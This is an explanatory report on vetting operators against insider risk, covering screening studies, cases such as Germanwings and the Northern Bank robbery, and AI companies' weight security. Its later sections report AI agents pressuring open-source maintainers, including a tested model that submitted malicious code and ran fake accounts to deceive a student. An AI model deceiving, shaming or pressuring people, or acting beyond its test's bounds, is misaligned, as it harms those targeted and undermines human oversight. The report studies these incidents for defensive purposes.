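The pathway is more useful for deciding what to do about an employee who already worries people. Unlike a personality score, it reminds managers that support at the right moment can take someone off the path. In *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, Shaw describes two scoring tools based on the pathway, one that takes about two hours per case and another that takes 20 minutes. He helped develop both, so he has an interest in the method's success.

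### The Defense Department's study of 2019

The pathway's popularity led the US Defense Department to consider acting on its first step. It asked its Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) whether testing most or all applicants, including soldiers, civilians and contractors, would be a fair, effective and efficient way to prevent insider attacks. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, October 2019) reported the answer.

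The study examined how strongly the evidence linked personal predispositions to attacks, how other organizations tested people, and what the department could learn from those organizations. Three researchers searched the unclassified literature. The team interviewed nine specialists by telephone between December 2018 and April 2019, each from a different federal organization. Eight were clinical psychologists and one was a social and personality psychologist. Six checked and approved the notes of their interviews, and the other three did not reply.

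The literature linked attacks to the Dark Triad, low agreeableness, low extraversion, a tendency to anger, poor social skills, and some serious illnesses that treatment had not controlled, such as psychosis. The specialists disagreed about how far testing should focus on mental illness. Baweja and colleagues call the evidence that predispositions matter "unequivocal", but concede that it comes largely from case studies, which cannot measure how strong the connection is or whether it holds for other people. An employer needs to know how strong the connection is to decide whom to reject.

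Researchers have found no single profile of an attacker. Introversion and narcissism are so common that using them for prediction would produce many false positives, and nobody knows how high a score should cause concern. Baweja and colleagues consider narcissism especially relevant to insider attacks, but wider research on misconduct only partly supports this. *Dark Personality Traits and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (2023), a review of 21 papers, linked narcissism to mistreating colleagues but not to harming the organization, while it linked psychopathy and Machiavellianism to both.

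Few federal agencies tested every applicant. The FAA gave all air traffic control candidates the MMPI-2 and sent those who scored above certain thresholds for further assessment. This could include a second test, given with a warning to answer honestly, and an interview with a psychologist. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program went further and included cognitive tests.

Testing every applicant would be expensive. One method designed for security screening doesn't rely on self-report. Instead, a clinician interviews the applicant and scores the interview, which takes three to three and a half hours. For 100,000 applicants, that would be roughly 180 years of full-time work for one clinician. The cheaper questionnaires depend on honesty, and Baweja and colleagues cite research in which between 24% and 50% of applicants deliberately slanted their answers. Infiltrators would have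 the strongest reason to do so, and websites already teach people how to falsify results. Universal testing could also damage morale and make people with mental health problems less willing to get treatment.

The study concluded that large-scale testing of applicants was premature. All nine specialists favored testing more people than the department did, but none favored testing everyone. Baweja and colleagues advised starting with the posts where a betrayal would do the most harm, and using the first results to choose a smaller group for full evaluation. They recommended tests with built-in validity scales. They also advised testing employees for cause after hiring, for example when a supervisor or co-worker reports a concern, because people change.

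They suggested studying whether test scores predict ordinary misconduct, which is common enough to study. The department could compare misconduct rates before and after it expanded testing. This is more practical than waiting for attacks, although a test that identifies people who steal or bully might miss a careful saboteur who does neither.

The advice is sound, but the specialists' unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems, because all nine were experts in giving or designing such tests. Testing for cause has the strongest justification. Even before testing, someone a colleague has reported is much more likely to have a problem, as were the 29 employees on the joint CIA and FBI list in the Ames investigation. The psychologist can also compare the person with how they were a year earlier.

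### The Germanwings crash

Testing for illness seems more promising than testing for disloyalty because illness has symptoms that doctors can recognize. The Germanwings crash shows that this helps little if doctors cannot or do not report what they find.

On 24 March 2015, Andreas Lubitz, the 27-year-old co-pilot of an Airbus flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend into the French Alps. He killed all 150 people on board, including himself.

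Lubitz passed the airline group's selection tests in 2008. Later that year he interrupted his training because of severe depression, and he returned in 2009 after treatment. The aviation doctors knew about this and gave him a medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. He passed his examination every year after that, most recently in July 2014, and the examiners found no reason for concern.

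The French accident investigator, the BEA, concluded in its 2016 report that Lubitz's symptoms had returned in December 2014, about five months after that examination. He feared he was losing his sight, although doctors found nothing wrong with his eyes. A French prosecutor said Lubitz had consulted 41 doctors in five years. Two weeks before the crash, one doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and referred him to a psychiatric hospital. A psychiatrist had prescribed antidepressants, and doctors had written him sick notes, some of which he never gave to Germanwings. German investigators found torn-up notes at his home, including one that covered the day of the crash.

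None of these doctors told the airline or the aviation authority. German law makes it an offence for doctors to reveal patients' secrets except to avert serious danger, and the BEA found no clear guidance on when the danger was great enough. A doctor who misjudged this could be prosecuted.

Lubitz also had strong reasons to hide his illness. He had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training and had no insurance that would replace his income if he became unfit to fly. He had written in an email that the condition on his medical certificate made such insurance hard to get. Reporting his symptoms would have ended the career he had wanted since he was a boy, with the debt still to pay. The BEA listed his probable fear of losing his licence and his lack of insurance among the factors that contributed to the crash.

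A 2018 European regulation, which took effect in February 2021 after a pandemic delay, requires airlines to arrange a psychological assessment of pilots before they start flying passengers and to give pilots access to a support program. It also strengthened the rules on alcohol and drug testing. A separate change added a fuller mental health assessment to the first medical examination for commercial pilots. National law continued to govern doctors' confidentiality.

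The new assessments would probably not have stopped Lubitz. He was well when the airline selected him, and his depression was already on record when he began to fly passengers. The support program addresses his situation more directly because it gives pilots who fear losing their licence someone to talk to before they have to tell the authority.

### Why aviation doctors oppose deep testing

The Aerospace Medical Association, a professional body for doctors who study and examine pilots, had considered routine testing before the Germanwings crash. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain became delusional in flight, and his co-pilot locked him out of the cockpit and landed safely. The association's working group advised against in-depth psychological testing in pilots' regular medical examinations. It argued that sudden psychosis is rare and that nobody can predict when it will begin. It kept this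 position after the crash, and an FAA advisory committee also found no convincing evidence that routine testing would make flying safer.

The association recommended that examiners spend more effort on common problems they can detect and treat, such as depression, anxiety, heavy drinking and troubles at home. An examiner can ask about sleep, mood and family in a few minutes, and a pilot who trusts the examiner may answer honestly. This approach seems right for most pilots, but it depends on that trust, and Lubitz's examiners had also assessed him by talking to him.

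Peer support tries to reach people outside formal examinations. A pilot calls a trained volunteer colleague, and mental health professionals supervise the volunteers. Calls stay confidential unless there is a serious danger. The volunteer might persuade the caller to take sick leave, see a doctor or deal with a debt. US airlines and unions have run a related scheme for pilots with alcohol and drug problems since the 1970s, and it has returned several thousand to work under medical monitoring.

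Peer support schemes probably help many more people than a personality test would, but researchers cannot count the crashes they have prevented. They also work worst for the most dangerous illnesses, since someone with psychosis may not believe they are ill and may never call. Peer support should therefore supplement medical examinations and the power to remove someone from duty, not replace them.

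### Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. Ivins died of a drug overdose in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. The Justice Department declared him solely responsible and closed the case in 2010, but no court tested the evidence.

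A federal judge allowed a panel of outside experts, led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, to examine Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. Its report, which became public in March 2011, described a long history of mental disturbance that began before the Army hired him. He had obsessively pursued members of a college sorority for decades and broken into its houses. The panel judged that this history should have disqualified him from a security clearance, and so from working with anthrax. It also found that the Army could have learned of it from warning signs in medical records that nobody had followed up.

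The panel thought the records supported the FBI's conclusion, but its opinion is circumstantial evidence and much weaker than it may appear. The experts knew whom the FBI had blamed before they read the files, so they faced the same hindsight problem as the studies of known spies, and they never interviewed Ivins. Some of his colleagues doubted that he could have made the spores unnoticed. In February 2011 a separate National Research Council committee reported that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from. The FBI had also spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him and agreed to a $5.8 million settlement.

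If the FBI was right that Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, following up on his medical records could have kept him away from anthrax. A questionnaire probably could not have, since he had hidden much of his history for years. If the FBI was wrong, his illness made an innocent man look guilty, and the pressure of the investigation may have contributed to his death. He had worked with dangerous material for more than 20 years before the letters without any known attack. His medical history was a good reason to restrict his access, but it did not show when he might do harm, or whether he ever would.

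### Whether stricter testing drives illness into hiding

There is good evidence that people hide mental illness when admitting it could lose them their job. Christopher Warner and colleagues compared US soldiers' answers on the Army's routine health screening after a tour in Iraq with soldiers' answers to an anonymous survey. The anonymous survey found two to four times as much depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thinking. The questions were similar, so most of the difference probably came from anonymity.

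Pilots behave in much the same way. In an anonymous survey published in 2016, about one pilot in eight met the threshold for probable depression, and 4% had had suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks. In a survey of 3,765 US pilots that William Hoffman and colleagues published in 2022, 56% had avoided medical care in some way because they feared losing their medical certificates, and 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a health questionnaire. Pilots with a grievance about the system may have been more likely to respond, so the true figures could be lower. Even at half those rates, a clean questionnaire would be poor evidence of good health.

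These studies show that people conceal illness, but they don't show that more testing makes people conceal more. The consequences of an honest answer probably matter more than the number of questions. A yearly examination that leads to treatment and a return to work might encourage people to come forward, while a single question that ends a career would encourage nearly everyone to lie. Until 2010 the FAA barred pilots who took antidepressants. It then began to allow certain drugs after a year of stable treatment, and gave pilots who had hidden their depression a limited time to admit it without penalty. The change made honesty less risky, but a pilot who had to stop flying for a year still had a strong reason to stay silent.

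Applicants' fear of losing or being denied a clearance can also exceed the real risk. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has estimated that about 5 in 100,000 people lose or fail to get a clearance solely because of a psychological issue. In 2017 the government narrowed the mental health questions on the SF-86 to a few serious conditions, hospital admissions and court-ordered treatment, partly to keep applicants from worrying about ordinary counseling. Publicizing such figures costs little and might do more to encourage honest answers than a better questionnaire would.

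Shaw hypothesizes that a period of suicidal thoughts may be a step toward insider attacks for some people, and he warns security managers not to assume that therapy has removed the danger. The hypothesis may prove correct, but if managers began to treat suicidal thoughts as a security warning, employees would learn not to mention them. The employer would then lose information about many people who need help, in exchange for a weak clue about a very few who might be dangerous.

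An employer can reduce concealment by treating time off the job as a precaution, as the nuclear reliability programs do, and by telling people what they must do to return. A few people would exploit being paid while off duty, but paying them is probably cheaper and more effective than giving every operator a long psychological examination.

People as ill as Lubitz may decide not to tell their employer, as he did, so somebody else has to be able to report them. In Canada, a doctor who believes that a pilot's condition is likely to endanger flying must inform the aviation authority, and the law protects doctors who do so in good faith. Such a duty could have grounded Lubitz in March 2015 if his doctors knew he was a pilot. It could also have made him avoid doctors, so a duty to report should cover only serious danger and exclude ordinary depression that is responding to treatment.

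## Operators who turn, are coerced or are persuaded after they are cleared

Most known insiders seem to have become dangerous after their employers cleared them, though some already were on their first day. People who respond to sabotage by demanding stricter hiring usually assume that the operator was dangerous from the start.

Robert Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy intelligence analyst, began spying for Israel in 1984, five years after his last reinvestigation. Band, Cappelli and colleagues (2006) cite both cases in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* to show that a past investigation guarantees little. Pollard is a weaker example because a better check might have kept the Navy from hiring him. The CIA had already turned him down for a job, reportedly because he admitted using drugs, and the Navy did not know.

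### The Carnegie Mellon study of sabotage

The US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined about 150 computer crimes that insiders committed in banking, government and other critical US sectors between 1996 and 2002. In 49 of them, the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organization or harm a particular person. *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) describes all 49 cases and analyzes more closely the 30 that had enough information on file.

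Most of these people were operators in the sense used here. About 86% held technical jobs, and 90% received administrator rights or other privileged access when they were hired.

| Finding | Share | Number of cases studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked after a negative event at work | 92% | 49 |
| Wanted revenge | 84% | 49 |
| Had already left the organization | 59% | 49 |
| Seemed disgruntled to other people | 57% | 49 |
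| Had a personal predisposition | 100% | 30 |
| Had already worried supervisors or co-workers | 97% | 30 |
| Took technical steps beforehand that the employer missed | 87% | 30 |

About 45 of the 49 saboteurs attacked after a negative event, typically a dismissal, demotion, transfer or dispute with the employer, so a check at hiring would have come before the apparent trigger. But American employers dismiss or lay off roughly 20 million people a year, and almost none of them sabotage anything. A dismissal is therefore a very poor guide to who will attack, though it is a much better guide to when an attack might come, and the employer can close the person's accounts by the date it takes effect.

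The finding about predispositions supports the opposite view, that the saboteurs were different from the start. Moore and colleagues argue that predispositions explain why some people attack while co-workers in the same conditions do not. All 30 saboteurs had at least one, but the category is very broad, covering arrests, hacking, addiction, panic attacks, bullying, poor personal hygiene and misuse of expenses. A background check could find an old arrest but not bullying that began in the job.

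Like the studies behind the critical pathway, this study had no comparison group of loyal employees. If an equally thorough search would find a predisposition in a third of loyal technical staff, then finding one would triple the odds that a person is a saboteur, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 330. That might justify some extra attention from a manager, but not rejecting a third of all applicants.

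Other people had noticed something wrong with 29 of the 30 before the attack. The signs included drug use, conflicts with colleagues, mood swings, absences and lies about qualifications. This is encouraging for programs that rely on co-workers, although colleagues also notice such signs in many people who never harm anyone. A manager who watched only for disgruntled staff would have missed about four in ten of the 49 saboteurs.

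More than half of the 30 saboteurs no longer had authorized access when they attacked. Three-quarters had created ways into the system that their employer did not know about, sometimes before they left. Moore and colleagues found that reprimands, suspensions and other sanctions were among the stressful events that preceded attacks. Punishing bad behavior without also limiting the person's access may therefore provoke sabotage, though ignoring the behavior is not safe either.

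### How many joined in order to do harm

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), then called the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), studied about 120 insider cases and reported its main findings in 2013. Only 6% were deliberate infiltrations, according to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine. About three-quarters of the acts were committed by people who, as NPSA's *Understanding insider threats* (2015) describes them, had no malicious intent when they joined but whose loyalties changed later.

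Most of the British cases involved leaking information or corrupting an internal process, and very few were sabotage. The split may differ for saboteurs, and it certainly differs for the North Korean technology workers, who apply for jobs under false names.

All these samples leave out people who got away with it. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 US defense cases from 1985 to 2017 and includes only people who were arrested and then pleaded guilty or were convicted. It therefore omits suspects who resigned quietly or who were not tried because a trial would have exposed too many secrets. The 30 Carnegie Mellon cases were chosen by the amount of information on file, which probably favored employees with long records of trouble. Moore and colleagues warn that their comparisons cannot be generalized with any confidence.

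Infiltrators are probably over-represented among the missing cases. If investigators were five times less likely to catch an infiltrator than any other insider, there would be 30 infiltrators, instead of 6, for every 94 other insiders, or about 24% of the total. Infiltrators would have to be almost 16 times harder to catch to make up half. So the claim that most insiders turn after joining would hold even if the data were considerably biased, but the exact percentage would change.

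Some dangerous people show signs before they are hired. In 2021 Wayne Couzens, a serving London police officer, kidnapped and murdered Sarah Everard. He had earlier worked for the police force that guards Britain's civil nuclear sites. In 2024 a public inquiry found evidence of sexual offending going back many years and concluded that he should never have become a police officer. Police forces responded by checking the records of over 307,000 officers and staff. Better vetting at the right time could probably have stopped Couzens from getting police powers.

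Some insiders are loyal enough when first hired but later return as infiltrators. Rodney Wilkinson worked at South Africa's Koeberg nuclear power station while it was under construction. He took plans of the site to the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid, and then went back to work there to carry out an attack. Bunn and Sagan (2014) report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that he set off explosives on the steel head of a reactor vessel in 1982, before the plant had started operating. When he returned, he had a genuine work record to recommend him.

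### Leonid Smirnov's uranium

Leonid Smirnov had worked for many years at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, which processed nuclear material. In 1992 he stole about 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 90%, which was roughly a twentieth of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

Smirnov took the uranium a little at a time over several months and kept it at home. The plant expected to lose a small percentage of material in processing, so thefts within that margin did not show up in its accounts. Police caught him by chance that autumn when he was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer. He was with acquaintances whom they suspected of an unrelated theft. A court gave him probation.

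Bunn and Sagan describe him as a trusted employee, and a background check in any earlier year would probably have found little to worry about. Then, in 1992, prices in Russia rose more than twentyfold and his wages lost most of their value. He later said that he wanted money for household goods and repairs to his flat.

Financial trouble is one of the main warning signs in vetting, but in Podolsk in 1992 it would have flagged nearly all of Smirnov's colleagues, who had suddenly become poor too. Presumably most of them did not steal uranium. An employer in that position cannot identify a thief from bank accounts, but it can raise wages and weigh the uranium more accurately.

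Political events can change loyalties just as quickly. In June 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi sent troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, the holiest Sikh shrine. Officials suggested moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her residence. Gandhi refused, because she could not claim to lead a secular country while excluding guards for their religion. On 31 October, two of the Sikh guards shot her dead. One had protected her for years and was her favorite.

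Bunn and Sagan count the decision as a security failure, and it was. But religion would have been a crude screen, since it would have flagged every Sikh guard because of what two of them intended. Her security chief later admitted that his team had reorganized her protection after death threats without considering that an attack could come from inside the house, which was a more basic mistake.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

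Sharif Mobley, a laborer from New Jersey, worked for contractors at several US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and passed the required checks. In March 2010 security forces in Yemen arrested him in a sweep against suspected members of al-Qaeda. Yemeni authorities accused him of killing a guard while he tried to escape from a hospital.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general then investigated his time at the plants. Some co-workers recalled that he had called non-Muslims infidels and warned them to look out if a holy war came, even though they belonged to the same union. Nobody had reported this. Plant staff had to report odd behavior, but apparently did not think this included extreme opinions from a man who did his job properly.

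No evidence has emerged that Mobley damaged a plant or planned to, so the co-workers who stayed silent may have failed to report someone who was never a danger to the reactors. Still, a remark about violence against colleagues was worth raising with a supervisor. A plant can ask staff to report talk of violence without asking them to report religious or political beliefs. Reports about beliefs would overwhelm supervisors and alienate loyal Muslim workers.

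The warnings about Nidal Hasan were much clearer. Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in November 2009. For years he had told colleagues and supervisors that suicide bombing was justified, defended Osama bin Laden and placed religious law above the US Constitution. An FBI-led task force also had emails between Hasan and a man the press identified as Anwar al-Awlaki, a prominent al-Qaeda preacher.

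Bunn and Sagan, drawing on work by the political scientist Amy Zegart, trace the failure to ordinary office incentives. Removing an officer as a security risk was slow and laborious for whoever started the process, and the Army was short of psychiatrists. Each post kept detailed files on its officers, which the Army destroyed when they moved on. The evaluations that followed officers to their next post contained yes-or-no answers and an overall rating. The Army was also short of mid-ranking officers, so supervisors were under pressure not to give bad reports.

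Hasan's evaluations were all positive, and a Senate inquiry found that they "flatly misstated" his performance. The Army had recently promoted him to major when an FBI-led team in Washington followed up the emails. The false praise in his personnel file misled the team, which decided that he was probably doing research and did not interview him.

Very few officers can have both publicly defended suicide bombing and written to a known terrorist, even in an army of more than a million people, many of whom say alarming things. It is easy to overrate a warning after an attack, but an interview would have taken only an afternoon and would have been worthwhile even if most officers who did both were harmless.

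Mobley's colleagues seem not to have realized that his remarks were reportable, so clearer training might have helped. Hasan's supervisors knew what they were seeing but had reasons to leave it to somebody else, so training would have done little unless the Army had also made it easier to act on a report.

*Economic Espionage*, a behavioral study by the US research organization MITRE, measured how often employees report recruitment attempts. The researchers sent employees staged recruitment messages, then interviewed people who had reported them and people who had not. They put the reporting rate at no more than 39%.

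A low reporting rate matters less if several people see the same warning. If each has an independent 39% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 63% with two witnesses, 77% with three and 92% with five. These figures are optimistic, because witnesses do not decide independently. Each may assume that someone else has already reported it, and a popular colleague or a hostile manager can silence them all. Several people heard Hasan's views, but this did not lead to a formal case against him.

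### The Northern Bank robbery

On a Sunday evening in December 2004, men dressed as police officers came to the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. They took the officials' relatives hostage and gave the two men instructions. The next day both officials went to work in Belfast as usual, and after their colleagues had gone home they helped the gang load about £26 million into a van. British and Irish authorities blamed the Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group, which denied it.

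The vault opened only if two managers worked together. This rule protected the bank against one dishonest manager, but the gang got around it by threatening both managers' families. Both men had passed whatever checks the bank made, and a further check before that Sunday would have found nothing.

Bunn and Sagan conclude that no vetting or monitoring system can stop people from acting to protect their families. They cite a 1980 RAND study of a range of major crimes, which found that coercing people by threatening their families often works. It would be unreasonable to expect staff to resist such threats, and an applicant who would sacrifice their family to protect a vault would be a very strange person to hire.

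Employers have more influence over what happens after the threat. Each man spent a full working day among colleagues while the gang held his relatives. If employers gave staff a discreet way to signal that they were under threat, and promised that security staff would put the hostages first, some victims might use it. Many would still stay silent, perhaps rightly if the gang seemed well informed.

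What later happened to one of the men, Chris Ward, probably makes this harder. Police suspected that he had helped the robbers willingly and that his family's ordeal was a sham. Prosecutors charged him in 2005. He denied it, the case collapsed, and the court acquitted him in October 2008. No court has convicted anyone of carrying out the robbery itself.

The police had reason to consider the possibility, since a corrupt manager could stage a kidnapping as cover. An accomplice and a hostage would look alike from outside, because both would open the vault, load the van and say afterwards that they had no choice. But an operator who has followed such a case could conclude that cooperating with the gang will lead to prosecution and that resisting it will get people killed. Employers that want coerced staff to come forward have to decide in advance how they will treat them, and tell all staff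 what they have decided.

### The engineer who believed the chatbot

Conversation with an AI system can also influence its operator. In 2021 Google asked Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in its responsible AI group, to test whether a language model called LaMDA would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. Over months of conversation, he came to believe that it was sentient and that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it.

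Lemoine put his case to Google's managers in spring 2022, and they rejected it. He tried to find the model a lawyer, contacted congressional staff about what he considered unethical conduct, and in June published transcripts of his conversations with the model. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

He was an experienced engineer whose job was to look for faults in the system. He described his conclusion as partly religious, so his existing beliefs probably shaped how he interpreted the model's answers. Most AI researchers thought he was wrong. Whether an AI system could be sentient is a serious question, but a model that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. His evidence was weak because it consisted mostly of the model's own statements.

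Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had made claims like Lemoine's. This suggests that few people react as he did, but a tester who came to the same view and kept quiet would look just like a loyal employee.

Lemoine told his employer first and acted openly, so his conduct was disclosure rather than sabotage. It embarrassed Google more than it harmed the company. An engineer who secretly held the same belief and had permission to alter or copy the model could do much more harm.

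### Who is swayed by AI

Several large experiments in 2025 measured how well AI models change people's minds. Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 Americans debate an issue online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without that information, it was about as persuasive as a human.

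Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, tested how well 19 AI models could persuade almost 77,000 British adults on 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and the more persuasive versions tended to make more false statements. The two studies differ on how much personal information helps, but the British one is far larger.

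An experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer to an operator's work. More than a thousand people took a quiz for money while a persuader, either an AI model or a person with a cash incentive, tried to steer their answers. The model was more persuasive than the human persuaders. It raised people's scores when it argued for correct answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. An automated system could similarly sway an operator who has to approve or reject its proposals.

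These experiments mostly measured average shifts in paid volunteers after short conversations. Operators might be harder to persuade because they know their system well and have been warned that it can be wrong, or easier to persuade because they spend months seeing it get most things right. A ten-minute debate can't show which effect is stronger.

The evidence on who is most easily swayed is thin. In a 2022 book, the political scientist Alexander Coppock reanalyzed many survey experiments on political persuasion and found that people of different ages, education levels and parties mostly changed their views in the same direction and by similar amounts. If that holds for AI persuasion, an employer would gain little by choosing operators from one group over another.

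Longer use may reveal larger differences. In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more or trusted it more tended to become more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not how long each person used it, so the heaviest users may already have been inclined to depend on it.

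### AI agents that put pressure on people

In 2026 AI systems put pressure on volunteers who maintain open-source software, in real projects rather than in a persuasion experiment. Anyone can inspect such software and propose changes to it. A maintainer decides which changes to accept, much as an operator decides whether to approve an automated system's next step.

In February an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a charting tool that programmers download about 130 million times a month. A volunteer maintainer rejected it because the project requires contributions to involve a human who understands the code. The agent then published an article attacking his character. He describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026).

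He had no employer to protect him and could have ended the trouble by giving in. The agent's owner was unknown at first but, according to a later post, came forward. It is unclear how much the agent decided for itself, since people who set up such agents often give them a personality and then leave them to run.

The more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July it had several models try to break into a simulated network. To find the limit of their abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organizations outside the test. One of these runs involved an OpenAI model. The other nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, as the company's *An alignment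 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

In the worst case described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

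Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, had posted a warning to the maintainer. The agent then used two accounts, one supposedly belonging to an engineer in Germany, to reply with detailed explanations of why he was wrong.

Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone," according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*. He then checked the code with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and stood by his warning. Anthropic also made the model that was deceiving him, so a fault common to both models could have given him the wrong answer. Asking Claude was still a better check than asking the accounts that were trying to persuade him.

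The agent's fake engineer served as a false second opinion. People reasonably take agreement between strangers as evidence, and an AI system can now fabricate any amount of such agreement. An operator who relies on a colleague to confirm a decision needs to know that the colleague exists and reached the view independently.

UK AISI warns against reading too much into a small number of events under unusual conditions, and it could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour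 in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prone to it.

The incident is good evidence that a model can pressure people this way without instructions to do so. We can infer little from it about how well the pressure works, because a successful deception might never have been discovered. The institute noted that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier as a backup.

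### Whether employers can select people who resist

Nobody appears to have shown that employers can identify in advance which operators will resist persuasion by an AI system. The 2025 studies measured how much people were persuaded on average. To test whether screening can do this, researchers would have to measure operators' resistance at hiring, put them to work with a capable system, and see whether those who resisted at the start also resisted a different, more persuasive attempt a year later.

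Testing whether staff can be deceived would be much easier than testing for disloyalty, because an employer can try to trick everyone on the staff and count who falls for it. Companies already run such tests for phishing, which uses fake emails to get people to open a dangerous link or file.

In one of the largest such studies, published in 2022, Daniele Lain and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. About a third of the employees fell for at least one. The usual remedy, a training page that appears after someone makes the mistake, did not make people more resistant and may have made some less so. Employees' combined reports did help the company spot new attacks quickly.

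A third is a large share, so susceptible people are easier to find, but an employer that rejected them all would need 50% more candidates to fill the same jobs. The other two-thirds would have shown only that they could resist the emails in that study. An AI system that talks to an operator every day could keep trying for longer, and next year's system will probably be more persuasive.

Selection also has to be very good to protect a team, because an attacker may need only one member. If each person has a one-third chance of falling for a deception over 15 months, the chance that nobody in a team of ten does is about 2%. If a selection test cut each person's risk by three-quarters, far more than any hiring test described so far, that chance would still be only about 42%. Real teams would differ, since colleagues can warn each other and one convincing deception can fool several people at once.

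Even a good test of resistance would therefore leave a large gap wherever a single operator can approve a dangerous step. Demir had passed no such test. He doubted himself and then checked the code with something that neither account controlled. An employer can require that check of every operator, including those who think they are hard to fool.

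## Vetting at AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have a harder time working out whom to vet than the owner of a nuclear plant does. Almost anyone who could harm a reactor has to enter a guarded site, so the owner knows roughly who those people are. An AI company's models are files and software that staff in several departments can reach over a network.

### Who can alter, copy or disable a model

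An employee can alter a model by changing its weights or its instructions. Staff who train models change the weights as part of their normal work, and they need not be senior. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model. Changing the instructions takes less skill, and in May 2025 someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot without permission.

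Copying a model requires access to its weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies four kinds of work that need this access: training, fine-tuning (extra training for a narrower purpose), running the model, and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the same project said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, though companies would probably confine the weights to data centres over time. A company that vetted only its data centre staff would miss anyone else with access to that hardware.

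Engineers who run the servers or control the encryption keys could disable a model. Users would notice within minutes, and the company could usually restart the service from a backup. A subtle alteration might go unnoticed for months, and the company could not undo the theft of a copy. Unless customers need the model to run without interruption, companies have more reason to worry about staff who can alter or copy it than about staff who can switch it off.

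Employees with no access to model weights can still take valuable know-how. RAND researchers point out that the know-how behind AI progress is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes it far harder to contain than weights.

### What companies are known to do

Google and OpenAI stepped up their vetting of staff and applicants in 2024, after US officials warned for two years about Chinese espionage, according to Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying*. Some employers hire outside firms for this. One, Strider Technologies, uses AI to flag people for closer examination, based on data about how foreign agents approach companies and their staff.

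The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights of unreleased models. It does not specify how thorough the checks must be.

The companies also train staff to recognize when a spy is approaching them. In one scenario at OpenAI, a spy keeps turning up with a child at a playground, befriends an employee who is there with their own child, and asks about work. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. This should help loyal employees who might otherwise talk too freely, but it does nothing to stop an employee who wants to help the spy.

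### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published a much more detailed plan in March 2026 as the first draft of its standard. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the highest of five levels that RAND defined in 2024 for protecting model weights. A company at that level could plausibly thwart attacks by the most capable states. Thiergart and colleagues picture an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, working for years with up to $1 billion. The contributors included OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security, but according to the acknowledgments, being listed does not imply agreement with the whole document.

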